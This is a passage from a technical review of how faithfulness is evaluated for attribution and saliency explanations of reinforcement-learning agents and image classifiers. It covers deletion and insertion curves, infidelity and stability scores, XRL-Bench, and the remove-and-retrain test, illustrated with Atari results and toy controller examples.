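For example, suppose three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first falls to 0.4 when a patch is blacked out. If the others rise to 0.45 and 0.15, their ratio is unchanged, so K is 1 and the saliency is 0.33. If they change to 0.15 and 0.45 instead, K falls to 0.65 and the saliency to 0.31. A feature that raises every Q-value equally does not change the softmax probabilities, so its saliency is zero.

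Huber and colleagues used only the insertion test, because they thought deletion was too similar to how these methods produce their maps. They started with every pixel replaced and restored 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. They tested 1,000 states per game with two replacement values, black and random noise, and recorded two outputs. One was the chosen action's Q-value divided by its value in the original state, which mainly reflects how good the state is. The other was an estimate of the advantage, the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions.

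Before the comparison, the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the five methods on a small set of representative Pac-Man states. For each method, they kept the settings with the best insertion scores among those that took at most three seconds per map. This is fairer than adjusting the settings until the maps look sensible, but it means they used insertion scores both to choose the settings and to evaluate the resulting maps.

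The mean insertion areas for Pac-Man include two extra variants that Huber and colleagues added after seeing the first results:

| Method (colour or blur it uses) | Advantage, black | Advantage, random | Q-value, black | Q-value, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA (black) | 1.70 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| SARFA (blur) | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion (black) | 1.23 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
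| Occlusion (grey) | −0.13 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With black replacement, SARFA had the best advantage score, far above a map of random numbers. With random replacement, the same SARFA maps scored below the random map. SARFA with blur showed the opposite pattern. Occlusion maps made with black also did better with black replacement, while those made with grey did better with random replacement. A tester who used only one replacement value could therefore conclude either that SARFA explains the agent's choices best or that it does worse than a random map.

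The scores also varied widely between states. SARFA's score of 1.70 had a standard deviation of 0.8, and its score of −0.74 had a standard deviation of 1.3. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the original methods on advantage with random replacement, but the margins were tiny compared with this variation. Breakout was an exception, as LIME did best on most measures there.

The choice of output mattered almost as much. With black replacement in Pac-Man, Occlusion scored far better than SARFA on the Q-value, but SARFA scored better on the advantage. The maps suggest that this is because most methods frequently highlighted the score display, which is a good clue to the value of the state but isn't needed to choose a move. SARFA highlighted it in none of the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at.

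Huber and colleagues also ran a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for image classifiers. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. Most methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer influences the decision most directly. The method's formula adds up changes in all the actions' Q-values. When Huber and colleagues modified it to count only changes in the chosen action's Q-value, the maps became much more sensitive to the weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

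This check can only rule methods out. Pairs of random maps had average similarities below 0.04, so a method that generated a new random map each time would pass easily.

### Explainers that learn from the policy

VisionMask trains a second network to draw the saliency maps, rather than altering patches and measuring the effect. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train this network on recorded states with the policy's weights frozen. It produces one mask for each action. Given only the pixels highlighted for its chosen action, the policy should still choose that action, and the masks for other actions should support the choice less. Given only the pixels outside a mask, the policy should favor no action. A penalty on area keeps the masks small.

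Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. The scores are areas under the curve for the chosen action's probability, in per cent:

| Environment | Deletion: VisionMask | Deletion: best other | Insertion: VisionMask | Insertion: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 20.4 | 18.9 (RISE) | 67.6 | 49.0 (Explainer) |
| Enduro | 32.9 | 33.3 (SARFA) | 41.2 | 39.1 (RISE) |
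| Seaquest | 6.4 | 7.6 (SARFA) | 34.3 | 30.0 (Explainer) |
| Ms Pac-Man | 17.0 | 18.8 (SARFA) | 62.8 | 59.2 (Explainer) |
| VizDoom | 14.2 | 14.4 (Explainer) | 18.1 | 17.6 (Explainer) |
| Highway driving | 19.8 | 20.0 (LIME, RISE) | 25.8 | 25.6 (SARFA) |

Explainer is an earlier method that trains a masking network for image classifiers. VisionMask had the best score in every comparison except deletion in Mario, but its lead was clear in only some of the games. In VizDoom and the driving task, its lead was half a percentage point or less.

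The comparison favours VisionMask in one respect, because Zuo and colleagues fill the hidden pixels with the same replacement value, usually the game's background colour, in both training and testing. VisionMask was therefore trained on the kind of altered screen used in the test, while a method such as RISE built its maps from darkened screens. The choice of value has a large effect. In Mario, changing it from background to black lowered VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7, a drop nearly as large as its lead over Explainer. The same change improved its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8, so neither value was better on both tests.

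Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an explainer for image classifiers directly on the area under the curve. Averaged over four classifiers, it had the best difference between insertion and deletion areas, at 0.494, although it came fifth on one classifier. A high score on the training objective is weak evidence of faithfulness, but the explainer also did well on separate tests, including one that randomised the classifier's weights.

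They also rescored three methods on one classifier, using noise, zero and blur as replacement values. The order of the three methods stayed the same, although their scores changed (their own method's ranged from 0.261 to 0.466). This is more reassuring than the Atari results, where the order reversed. However, their explainer was trained with all three kinds of replacement, and three methods on one classifier are too few to show that such reversals are generally absent for classifiers.

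### Where the curves fail for policies

The obvious output to track when testing a classifier is the probability of the predicted class, but a policy may offer action probabilities, Q-values, advantages or just the selected action. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tracks how often the predicted class flips, and a tester could count changes of action in the same way. But Zuo and colleagues note that an agent's other actions are often nearly as probable as the one it chooses. If three actions have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, deleting an almost irrelevant pixel can change the selected action, whereas a fall in the selected action's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 does not. The probabilities matter for an agent that samples its actions, and the flips matter for one that always takes the most probable action.

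Q-values create another problem, because a blank screen doesn't necessarily have a low value. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a fully replaced screen a higher Q-value than the original state. Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 turned the curves for these states upside down.

#### Frames that still contain the deleted information

Atari agents usually receive several recent frames so that they can detect motion. In Huber and colleagues' experiments, the input has four frames, and altering a pixel changes it in all four. But a moving ball is in a different spot in each frame. If an explanation correctly ranks the ball's latest position first, deleting that position leaves three earlier images of the ball on the screen. A network that has learned to track motion may be able to infer the ball's current position from these. If it does, the output stays high and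 the correct explanation gets a poor score.

A stationary object has no such trail, so the test is likely to give worse scores to explanations that highlight moving objects, which are often what matters in a game. Deleting whole objects from every frame would avoid this bias, but requires a way to find them.

#### Flips that do not affect the return

A deletion curve can fall just as far at the road-sign vehicle's first junction, where either turn gives the same return, as at the second, where a wrong turn gives a much lower return. If Q-values for the original state are available, a tester can weight each flip by the old action's value minus the new one's. This gives 8 − 8 = 0 at the first junction and 9 − (−1) = 10 at the second. The weighting accounts for only one mistaken action, since the Q-values assume that the agent sees everything again afterwards.

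Kim and Park provide some evidence that sensitivity and importance to the outcome differ for robot policies. They ranked blocks of input by their immediate effect on the action and, separately, by their effect on the completed task, then deleted the blocks while the robot was running. The second ranking was clearly better at identifying the blocks whose loss made the task fail.

#### Replacement values that decide the result

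The tank shows how a change of replacement value alone can alter the ranking. The controller and the settled state are the same in every row:

| Replacement | Inflow deleted first | Level deleted first | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set level, no inflow | 0.325 | 0.775 | Inflow |
| Empty tank, no inflow | −0.3 | −1.1 | Level |
| First state of the run (x = 0, d = 1) | 1.075 | 1.025 | Level |
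| Average of the settled log | 1.1 | 1.1 | Neither |

In the second row, the gauge measures height above the floor, so a reading of zero means an empty tank, and the level again appears to matter most. The third row compares the current action with the first action of the run, which was 1.0. Only the level has changed since then, so it accounts for the whole difference. In the last row, the replacement values equal the original ones, so the action does not change.

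These results are all calculated correctly, but they answer different questions, such as why the outflow is 1.1 instead of 0, or why it is 1.1 instead of 1.0. Huber and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Pac-Man. Because the game's background is black, blacking out an object resembles removing it from the maze, so SARFA with black replacement shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action.

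Some researchers average over replacement values instead. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for instance, combines black, mean and blur. Averaging prevents anyone from choosing the most favorable value, but it can hide a reversal. In Pac-Man, the mean of SARFA's two advantage scores is 0.48 with black maps and 0.68 with blurred ones. Both means are well above the random map's −0.08, even though the black version did worse than random on one of the two tests.

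Researchers also disagree about which curve to trust. Huber and colleagues left out deletion, but *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers it because it starts from a real input, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. The paper also reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. For policies, the argument for deletion seems stronger, at least for the first part of the curve, because a game screen missing 5% of its pixels is closer to what the agent saw in training than one missing 95%. Samek and colleagues, who plotted similar curves in 2016, stopped after replacing about a sixth of the image, so more of the area they measured comes from images that are mostly intact.

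Deletion tests whether the output depends on the highlighted features, and insertion tests whether those features are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two closely related measures for text can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute such conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and they think the purpose of the explanation should determine those choices. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* notes that a large area under the insertion curve shows only that the retained pixels are sufficient along the one sequence of altered images that the tester used.

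#### States from the unaltered policy

Huber and colleagues took their states from the agents' own play, and Zuo and colleagues took theirs from runs of the policies they were explaining. A policy that really lacked a feature would act differently and soon reach other states, which these curves don't cover.

Even for the complete policy, a log may omit the states that matter most. The altered tank controller, which makes small disturbances grow, agrees with the original at levels of 0.2 and zero, so its deletion areas are again 0.325 and 0.775. At a level of 0.3, the two controllers' curves would start from different actions, but the settled log contains no such state. Even if it did, a tester who kept only the rankings would miss the difference, because both controllers would rank inflow first there too.

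### The case for keeping the test

These curves take little compute. Huber and colleagues' test uses about 84 queries for each of 1,000 states, or 84,000 in total, for one method, one game and one replacement value. Each query returns every Q-value, so the same queries cover both outputs they tracked. The test needs no simulator, and neither do the related scores in XRL-Bench, a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning. Retraining the policy without the deleted features would deal with unfamiliar inputs, but Hama and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute.

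The curves also have an advantage over credits computed only from the policy's log, because computing them requires running the policy on altered inputs. The valve stuck at 1.1 has the same settled log and the same conditional credits as the tank's controller. Replacing the inputs with zero distinguishes them, because the controller's action falls to zero while the valve's stays at 1.1.

The curves also distinguish the two road-sign agents, which conditional replacement credited identically. Agent A uses only the direction, so its probability of turning right falls from 1 to 0.5 when the tester covers the direction, and covering the distance has no effect. Its deletion area is 0.625 with direction first and 0.875 with distance first. Agent B can use either feature, so its probability falls only when both are covered, and its area is 0.875 in both orders. Cumulative deletion therefore shows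 that Agent B depends on the sign, which covering one feature at a time would not.

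## Infidelity, sensitivity and prediction-gap scores

A deletion area depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the features, so it cannot detect wrong attribution values when the order is right. Infidelity, defined in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), can detect them because it measures the size of the errors when the attribution is used to predict how the model's output will respond to changes in the inputs. The paper also defines maximum sensitivity, which measures how much the attribution itself changes between neighbouring inputs.

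### The two formulas

Let f(s) be the model's output in state s, and let φ be the attribution, with one number per feature. The tester chooses a distribution of perturbations and draws from it a perturbation I, which lists the amount to subtract from each feature. The infidelity of φ is

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − [f(s) − f(s − I)] )² ]

I·φ is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. This is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. E denotes the average over all the perturbations drawn, and a perfect score is zero.

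Maximum sensitivity is

SENS = max ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ over all s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ r

The bars denote the length of a vector, and the radius r sets how far from s the tester looks. In practice, the tester samples random neighbours and takes the largest change found. The formula doesn't include the model's output, so an explanation that gives the same numbers for every input scores zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues point this out themselves and call such an explanation vacuous.

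### The tank's score

The tank's policy is u = 0.5x + 1.0d, and its gradient attribution consists of the two slopes, (0.5, 1.0). Suppose a perturbation lowers the level reading by a and the inflow reading by b. The attribution predicts that the outflow will fall by 0.5a + 1.0b. The actual fall is

[0.5x + 1.0d] − [0.5(x − a) + 1.0(d − b)] = 0.5a + 1.0b

The error is zero for every a and b, so the infidelity is zero whatever perturbations the tester chooses. The maximum sensitivity is also zero, because a linear policy has the same slopes in every state.

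This perfect score confirms the explanation of the action. Infidelity is an open-loop score, so it does not measure how losing a sensor would affect the tank.

Yeh and colleagues warn against comparing slopes with contributions, such as the Shapley credits of 0.1 for level and 1.0 for inflow. A contribution already includes the size of the input, so the tester adds up the contributions of the deleted features without multiplying them by anything. The Shapley credits predict the fall in outflow exactly when one reading at a time is set to zero. Credits of 0.50 for level and 0.51 for inflow, which had the same deletion area as the correct ones, have an infidelity of about 0.20. Contributions are less stable than slopes. If the inflow reading rises by 0.1, so does its contribution, while its slope stays at 1.0. Both explanations describe the policy perfectly, but only the slopes have a maximum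 sensitivity of zero.

### What the perturbation decides

For a policy that is not linear, no attribution may fit every perturbation, and the best one depends on which perturbations the tester draws. Yeh and colleagues derive it. Provided the perturbations vary enough in all directions, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(s) − f(s − I))]

which is the formula for a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations. Several familiar explanation methods turn out to be solutions for particular choices of I:

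| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| One feature at a time set to zero | The effect of deleting that feature alone |
| Random subsets set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| All features moved to one fixed baseline | Any attribution that adds up to the total change |

For the middle two rows, the tester multiplies the optimal numbers by the feature values to get the familiar form. Drawing perturbations with Shapley weights therefore guarantees that Shapley values will score best, as Yeh and colleagues confirmed in an experiment. Sarpong and Commey write that Gaussian perturbations test robustness to noise, while sparse ones test feature removal. Shanklin and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of comparison inputs as part of a faithfulness score's definition. They also prove that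 infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from either of two common deletion measures for text.

The last row of the table is the most dangerous because an explanation that ignores the inflow altogether gets a perfect score. In the settled tank, setting both readings to zero lowers the outflow from 1.1 to 0, and the slopes (5.5, 0) predict this fall exactly, since 5.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. Setting one reading at a time to zero reveals the flaw, giving the explanation an infidelity of 1.0.

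Infidelity can also detect the altered controller, which matches the original at levels of zero and 0.2 but responds in the wrong direction in between. Its true slope at 0.2 is −0.5. Here are the scores of two attributions for this controller when the tester changes only the level:

| Attribution (level, inflow) | Level moved 0.1 up or down | Level set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.01 | 0 |
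| (−0.5, 1.0) | 0 | 0.04 |

Small movements show that the controller will amplify a disturbance. Setting the level to zero hides this and favours the explanation that would be right for the original controller. An engineer worried about stability should therefore use the small movements.

In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues, matching the perturbation to the question helped people tell what a classifier relied on. The researchers trained two classifiers on pictures that combined a photo of a bird or frog with a caption. One classifier relied on the photo and the other on the caption, and both were more than 95% accurate. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed which half of the picture the classifier used. They were right 47% of the time with gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance, but 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity.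 The perturbations behind that explanation removed exactly the left or right half of the picture, so they built in the knowledge that the classifier relied on one half. Someone studying an unfamiliar policy would not have that kind of knowledge.

### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) brought scores from this family to reinforcement learning. In four of its six environments, the state is a table of numbers: Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions; Lunar Lander, with 8 features; Flappy Bird, with 12; and CartPole, with 4, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In the other two, Breakout and Pong, the agent plays from the screen. The basketball agent uses a network that outputs a policy directly, and the other agents are deep Q-networks.

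Five of the benchmark's seven explainers work on both kinds of state: integrated gradients, SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues (here called Perturbation Saliency), and DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, which approximate Shapley values from the network's internals or gradients. The other two, TabularLIME and Xiong and colleagues' own TabularSHAP, work only on tables.

TabularSHAP trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent's logged actions, then computes Shapley values for the trees, without using the policy network. In the basketball game it takes 0.003 seconds per state, compared with about 10 seconds for GradientSHAP or TabularLIME. But two policies that produce the same log, such as the road-sign vehicle's Agents A and B, will get the same explanation.

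Each explainer gets five scores:

- AIM: the tester sets the k most important features to zero and records how often the action stays the same. Low is good.
- AUM: the tester does this to the k least important features. High is good.
- PGI: the tester adds a little Gaussian noise to the k most important features and records the average change in output, E|f(s) − f(s′)|. High is good.
- PGU: the tester adds the noise to the k least important features. Low is good.
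- RIS, or relative input stability: the tester finds the largest percentage change in the explanation relative to the percentage change in the input. Low is good.

The first four are areas under the curve over all values of k, or every tenth value for images. PGI and PGU resemble infidelity with small perturbations, but they use only the ranking, so they cannot be used to check the size of an attribution.

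### The clash on CartPole

TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight masking comparisons on tables. The CartPole scores, however, don't agree about it:

| Explainer | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) | RIS (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
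| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP is clearly the best on masking, but noise in the features it ranks as unimportant moves the output more (0.522) than noise in the features it ranks as important (0.452). TabularLIME has the opposite problem. Noise in the features it ranks as important moves the output more, but masking them preserves the action more often than masking the unimportant ones.

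Xiong and colleagues, who invented TabularSHAP, attribute its middling results on PGI and PGU to the noise these scores use, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis and gives imprecise results. But masking and noise scores can disagree without either being faulty, as the tank shows. When its gauge measures height above the floor, masking ranks the level first, with an effect of 2.6 against 1.0 for the inflow. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the outflow by an average of 0.04 when added to the level and 0.08 when added to the inflow. The explanation that does best on masking therefore has a PGU twice its PGI. The rankings differ because masking measures the effect of a large move to one particular point, while small noise measures the slope.

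The scores may also measure changes in different outputs. AIM and AUM depend on which action the agent chooses, while the prediction gaps depend on the output for that action. In Lunar Lander the gaps exceed 5, so they can hardly be differences in probability and are probably differences in Q-values. The gaps would then reflect features that raise the Q-values of both CartPole actions equally. Nothing in the training of TabularSHAP's trees would lead them to rank such features highly, because they learn only from the actions.

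I would trust the masking scores somewhat more than usual for CartPole, because an all-zero observation represents a motionless, upright pole on a centred cart, a state familiar from the agent's training.

In Pong, by contrast, masking hardly distinguishes the explainers. After the least important pixels are masked, the policy chooses the same action in 15% to 17% of cases, whichever explainer ranks the pixels. A random guess among six actions would match about 17% of the time.

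### Two ranking rules and a stored log

Some explainers give negative values to features that count against the chosen action. Xiong and colleagues therefore ranked features in two ways, by absolute value and by signed value, and reported whichever result was better. A user has to pick one ranking without knowing which will score better, so the published figures are somewhat too favorable. The comparison is also uneven, because SARFA and Perturbation Saliency produce only positive values and get the same order from both rankings, while the other five explainers get two attempts. The tables include no random ranking to show how much a second attempt improves the result.

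XRL-Bench computes all its scores on stored states, using datasets that each hold between 3,776 and 219,392 state-action pairs from the trained agents' own play. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly remove what an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. XRL-Bench has no such score, so, like deletion curves, it does not show whether a changed action lowers the return.

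Few later researchers seem to have adopted the benchmark. The leaderboards in its code repository, Fuxi AI Lab's *XRL-Bench*, list only the original explainers with their original scores. Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with its rivals on a different set of metrics. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) combine Shapley values with a simple imitation of the policy, much as TabularSHAP does, but they evaluate the imitation by how well it matches the policy and by the return it achieves. More broadly, Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning compared their explanations with those of any other method.

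### A bug in a game bot

Xiong and colleagues also report that TabularSHAP helped engineers at NetEase, the company behind the benchmark, repair a bot for the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players follow a left attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but the bots tended to attack twice before using it.

The engineers first looked at what triggered ShengLong across many games. The top factors, such as whether the skill was available and whether the opponent was on the ground, seemed sensible. They then examined one faulty episode, in which the bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong only at step 12. According to TabularSHAP, the bot didn't use the skill at step 11 mainly because the input for its availability was 0. This value was wrong because a bug in the programming interface made the game treat the bot as off the ground after an attack, so the skill appeared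 unavailable. After the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert combination.

This is better evidence than a plausible-looking chart, because the explanation identified a specific input and correcting that input was followed by the expected change in behaviour. Still, it is one success, reported by the method's inventors, with no comparison. Another explainer, or an engineer who printed the availability flag at step 11, might also have found the bug. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), a workshop proposal, would build a benchmark from such cases, measuring how well explanations help a coder diagnose and repair faulty agents. A language model would replace the human coder, a substitution on which the proposal invites criticism. A good result would still be evidence that the explanations are useful, rather than that they are faithful.

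### When an explanation should change abruptly

The fifth XRL-Bench score, relative input stability, comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. For a state s and its neighbours s′, it is

RIS = max over s′ of ‖(φ(s) − φ(s′)) / φ(s)‖ / max( ‖(s − s′) / s‖, ε )

where the divisions by φ(s) and s are feature by feature and ε is a small constant. The percentages allow comparison between explainers whose numbers differ in scale, but they break down at zero. The tank's level reading is exactly 0 when the water is at the set level, and a feature that the policy ignores should have an attribution of 0.

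Agarwal and colleagues compare only neighbours that receive the same predicted class, but the formula printed in *XRL-Bench* lacks this condition. The omission is serious for policies, because an agent may rightly brake in one state and accelerate in the next, and the reasons for the two actions may have little in common.

Trained policies often switch like this. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that control simulated bodies and can choose any force within a range. The agents kept choosing the extremes, particularly in tasks with a walking figure, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. Agents trained to use only the extremes generally performed about as well. In theory, when effort isn't penalised, the best action maximises a quantity that is linear in the action, so it lies at one end of the range. In a version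 of CartPole that starts with the pole hanging down, the agent that could choose any force used extreme forces to swing the pole up and forces near zero to balance it.

A stability score can favor a wrong explanation over a correct one. Suppose the tank's controller keeps its formula but the valve can release no more than 1.2. With an inflow of 1, the valve is fully open at any level above 0.4. Below that level the slopes of the outflow are (0.5, 1.0), and above it they are (0, 0), because a little more water makes no difference to a fully open valve. The correct explanation therefore changes completely between levels of 0.39 and 0.41, and its maximum sensitivity is 1.12. An explanation that gave (0.5, 1.0) everywhere would have a sensitivity of zero but would be wrong whenever the valve was fully open.

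Agarwal and colleagues recognise that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour differs. They offer two alternatives to RIS. One divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal representation, and the other divides it by the change in the network's output. For the limited valve, dividing by the change in output gives a worse score than RIS does. The outflow rises only from 1.195 to 1.2 between the two levels while both slopes fall by 100%, so the correct explanation gets an instability of about 280.

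An on/off valve causes the reverse error. Suppose it releases 2 units when the level is above the set level and nothing otherwise. The slope is zero on both sides of the switch, so the gradient attribution is (0, 0), even though the level alone decides the outflow. This attribution is stable and has zero infidelity for any perturbation too small to cross the switch. Larger perturbations raise its infidelity, but no attribution can fit them exactly. At a level of 0.05, moving the reading down by 0.1 changes the outflow by 2, while moving it up by 0.1 changes nothing. The best slope is 10, which still has an infidelity of 1. A high infidelity may therefore reflect a sharp switch in the policy rather than a poor attribution, so comparing scores between policies is risky.

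Stability is also easy to obtain. In Zuo and colleagues' comparison, RISE had the most stable maps in all six environments. Its maps were also by far the least sparse, spreading importance almost evenly over the screen. They scored 0.5% to 2% for sparseness, against 48% to 98% for VisionMask. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues tested seven explanations and found that the one they had optimised for infidelity had the lowest infidelity but the highest sensitivity. A constant explanation can be correct, however. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, so its Shapley values were rightly negligible.

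If an explanation highlights the ball in one frame and the score display in an almost identical frame, while the policy responds to both frames in the same way, the explanation is probably faulty. Yeh and colleagues proved that where an explanation varies much more than the function it explains, its infidelity must be large at some nearby point. They also found that averaging an explanation over slightly altered inputs often lowered both its sensitivity and its infidelity. For gradients on handwritten digits, sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

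One definition collected in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) requires an explanation to stay nearly the same only when unimportant features vary a little. Under this definition, the limited valve's explanation could change when the level crosses a threshold without counting as unstable, but the tester would need to know already which features are unimportant. It is more practical to treat instability as a reason to measure infidelity on each side of the change. For the limited valve at levels of 0.35 and 0.45, changing one reading at a time by 0.02 gives zero infidelity for both explanations, so the abrupt change comes from the policy. If an explainer gave the original controller slopes of (0.5, 1.0) at a level of 0.20 and (1.0, 0.5) at 0.21, the same check would give zero infidelity for the first pair and positive infidelity for the second, so the change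 would come from the explainer.

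## Removing features and retraining

Deletion curves and infidelity can't show whether an output changed because information was missing or because the altered input was unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two causes with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which trains a new network on data with the features already removed. If the new network still does badly, unfamiliar inputs can't be the reason.

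### The procedure

To score an explainer for an image classifier, a tester does the following:

1. Train the classifier, and have the explainer rank the pixels of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction of each image's pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random initial weights, on the altered training images.
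4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other fractions, with several training runs for each.

An explainer scores better when the retrained network's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues compare every explainer with a random ranking and an edge-detection filter, neither of which uses the network.

On ImageNet, their original network was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Information lost from the images can therefore explain at most 13 points of the 76-point fall.

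Surprisingly, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients, all did worse than the random ranking on three datasets and at every fraction of features removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both explain 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the results and VarGrad takes their variance. The study required 2,700 training runs, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets.

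### Sixteen features, four of them informative

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 features, and feature i has the value

aᵢz/10 + bᵢη + εᵢ/10

where z and η are random numbers shared by all the features of an example, and εᵢ is separate noise. The label is whether z is positive. Only the first four features have a nonzero aᵢ, so only these four contain any trace of z. The model is a linear one, fitted by least squares.

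The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under this ranking, so a tester could have mistaken it for a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the first informative feature was removed.

The formula suggests that this result may not favor retraining as clearly as it seems to. The shared noise η is ten times as large as the signal, so a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. In the simplest case there are two features, z/10 + η and η. The second is useless for predicting z by itself, but the best estimate of z is ten times the difference between them, so the model relies on both equally. Deleting the second ruins the estimate, so the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflects this model's reliance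 on it.

The retrained model can cancel η by comparing the four informative features with one another, and it no longer needs the other 12. ROAR thus recovers the task ground truth in this experiment, while the test that takes less compute comes closer to what the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network they test is not the one they explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the inputs were of no use or other inputs duplicate them. They measure accuracy after removing different fractions of the inputs, hoping to see a sudden drop when the last duplicate is removed. They also advise masking, before retraining, any inputs that the original model is known to ignore. This prevents the new model from learning to use them, but people rarely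 know which inputs a deep network ignores.

### Masks that score well because of their shape

A network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, so the arrangement of the missing pixels matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which involves a classifier. These are the accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

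| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

If the rectangle were an explanation, ROAR would rate it far above the scattered pixels, although both are equally ignorant of the classifier.

Song and colleagues base their argument on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a saliency map without using the image or the network therefore cannot add information about the network, so a better ROAR score after blurring is not evidence of a more informative map.

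They prove that a map can even improve its score by losing all its information. In their example, an input consists of two coin flips and the label is the first coin. An explainer ranks each coin top half the time, depending on what the model relies on, so removing the top coin leaves the label in the input half the time. A fixed map that always ranks the first coin top contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because removing its top coin always removes the label from the input.

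The same thing happened with real images. Over three datasets, nine maps and three fractions, Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each point with the largest value nearby lowered it in 74. Song and colleagues also measured how much each mask varies from one pixel to the next. A linear fit on this measure explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy between explainers, depending on the dataset and fraction. ROAD, a variant that Rong and colleagues designed in 2022 to stop the shape of the mask from revealing the label, had the same problem.

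The 76 improvements do not prove that ROAR was wrong each time, because blurring can also remove noise from a map, and a less noisy ranking may be more accurate. The rectangle's result is harder to explain this way. Song and colleagues would keep the test, but they recommend against ranking explainers by ROAR alone and suggest reporting the smoothness of the masks beside the scores.

### Attributions with a minus sign

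*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for the poor scores of established methods. ROAR removes the features with the highest attribution values first, so features with negative values, which count against the predicted class, stay in the image even though they may be highly informative.

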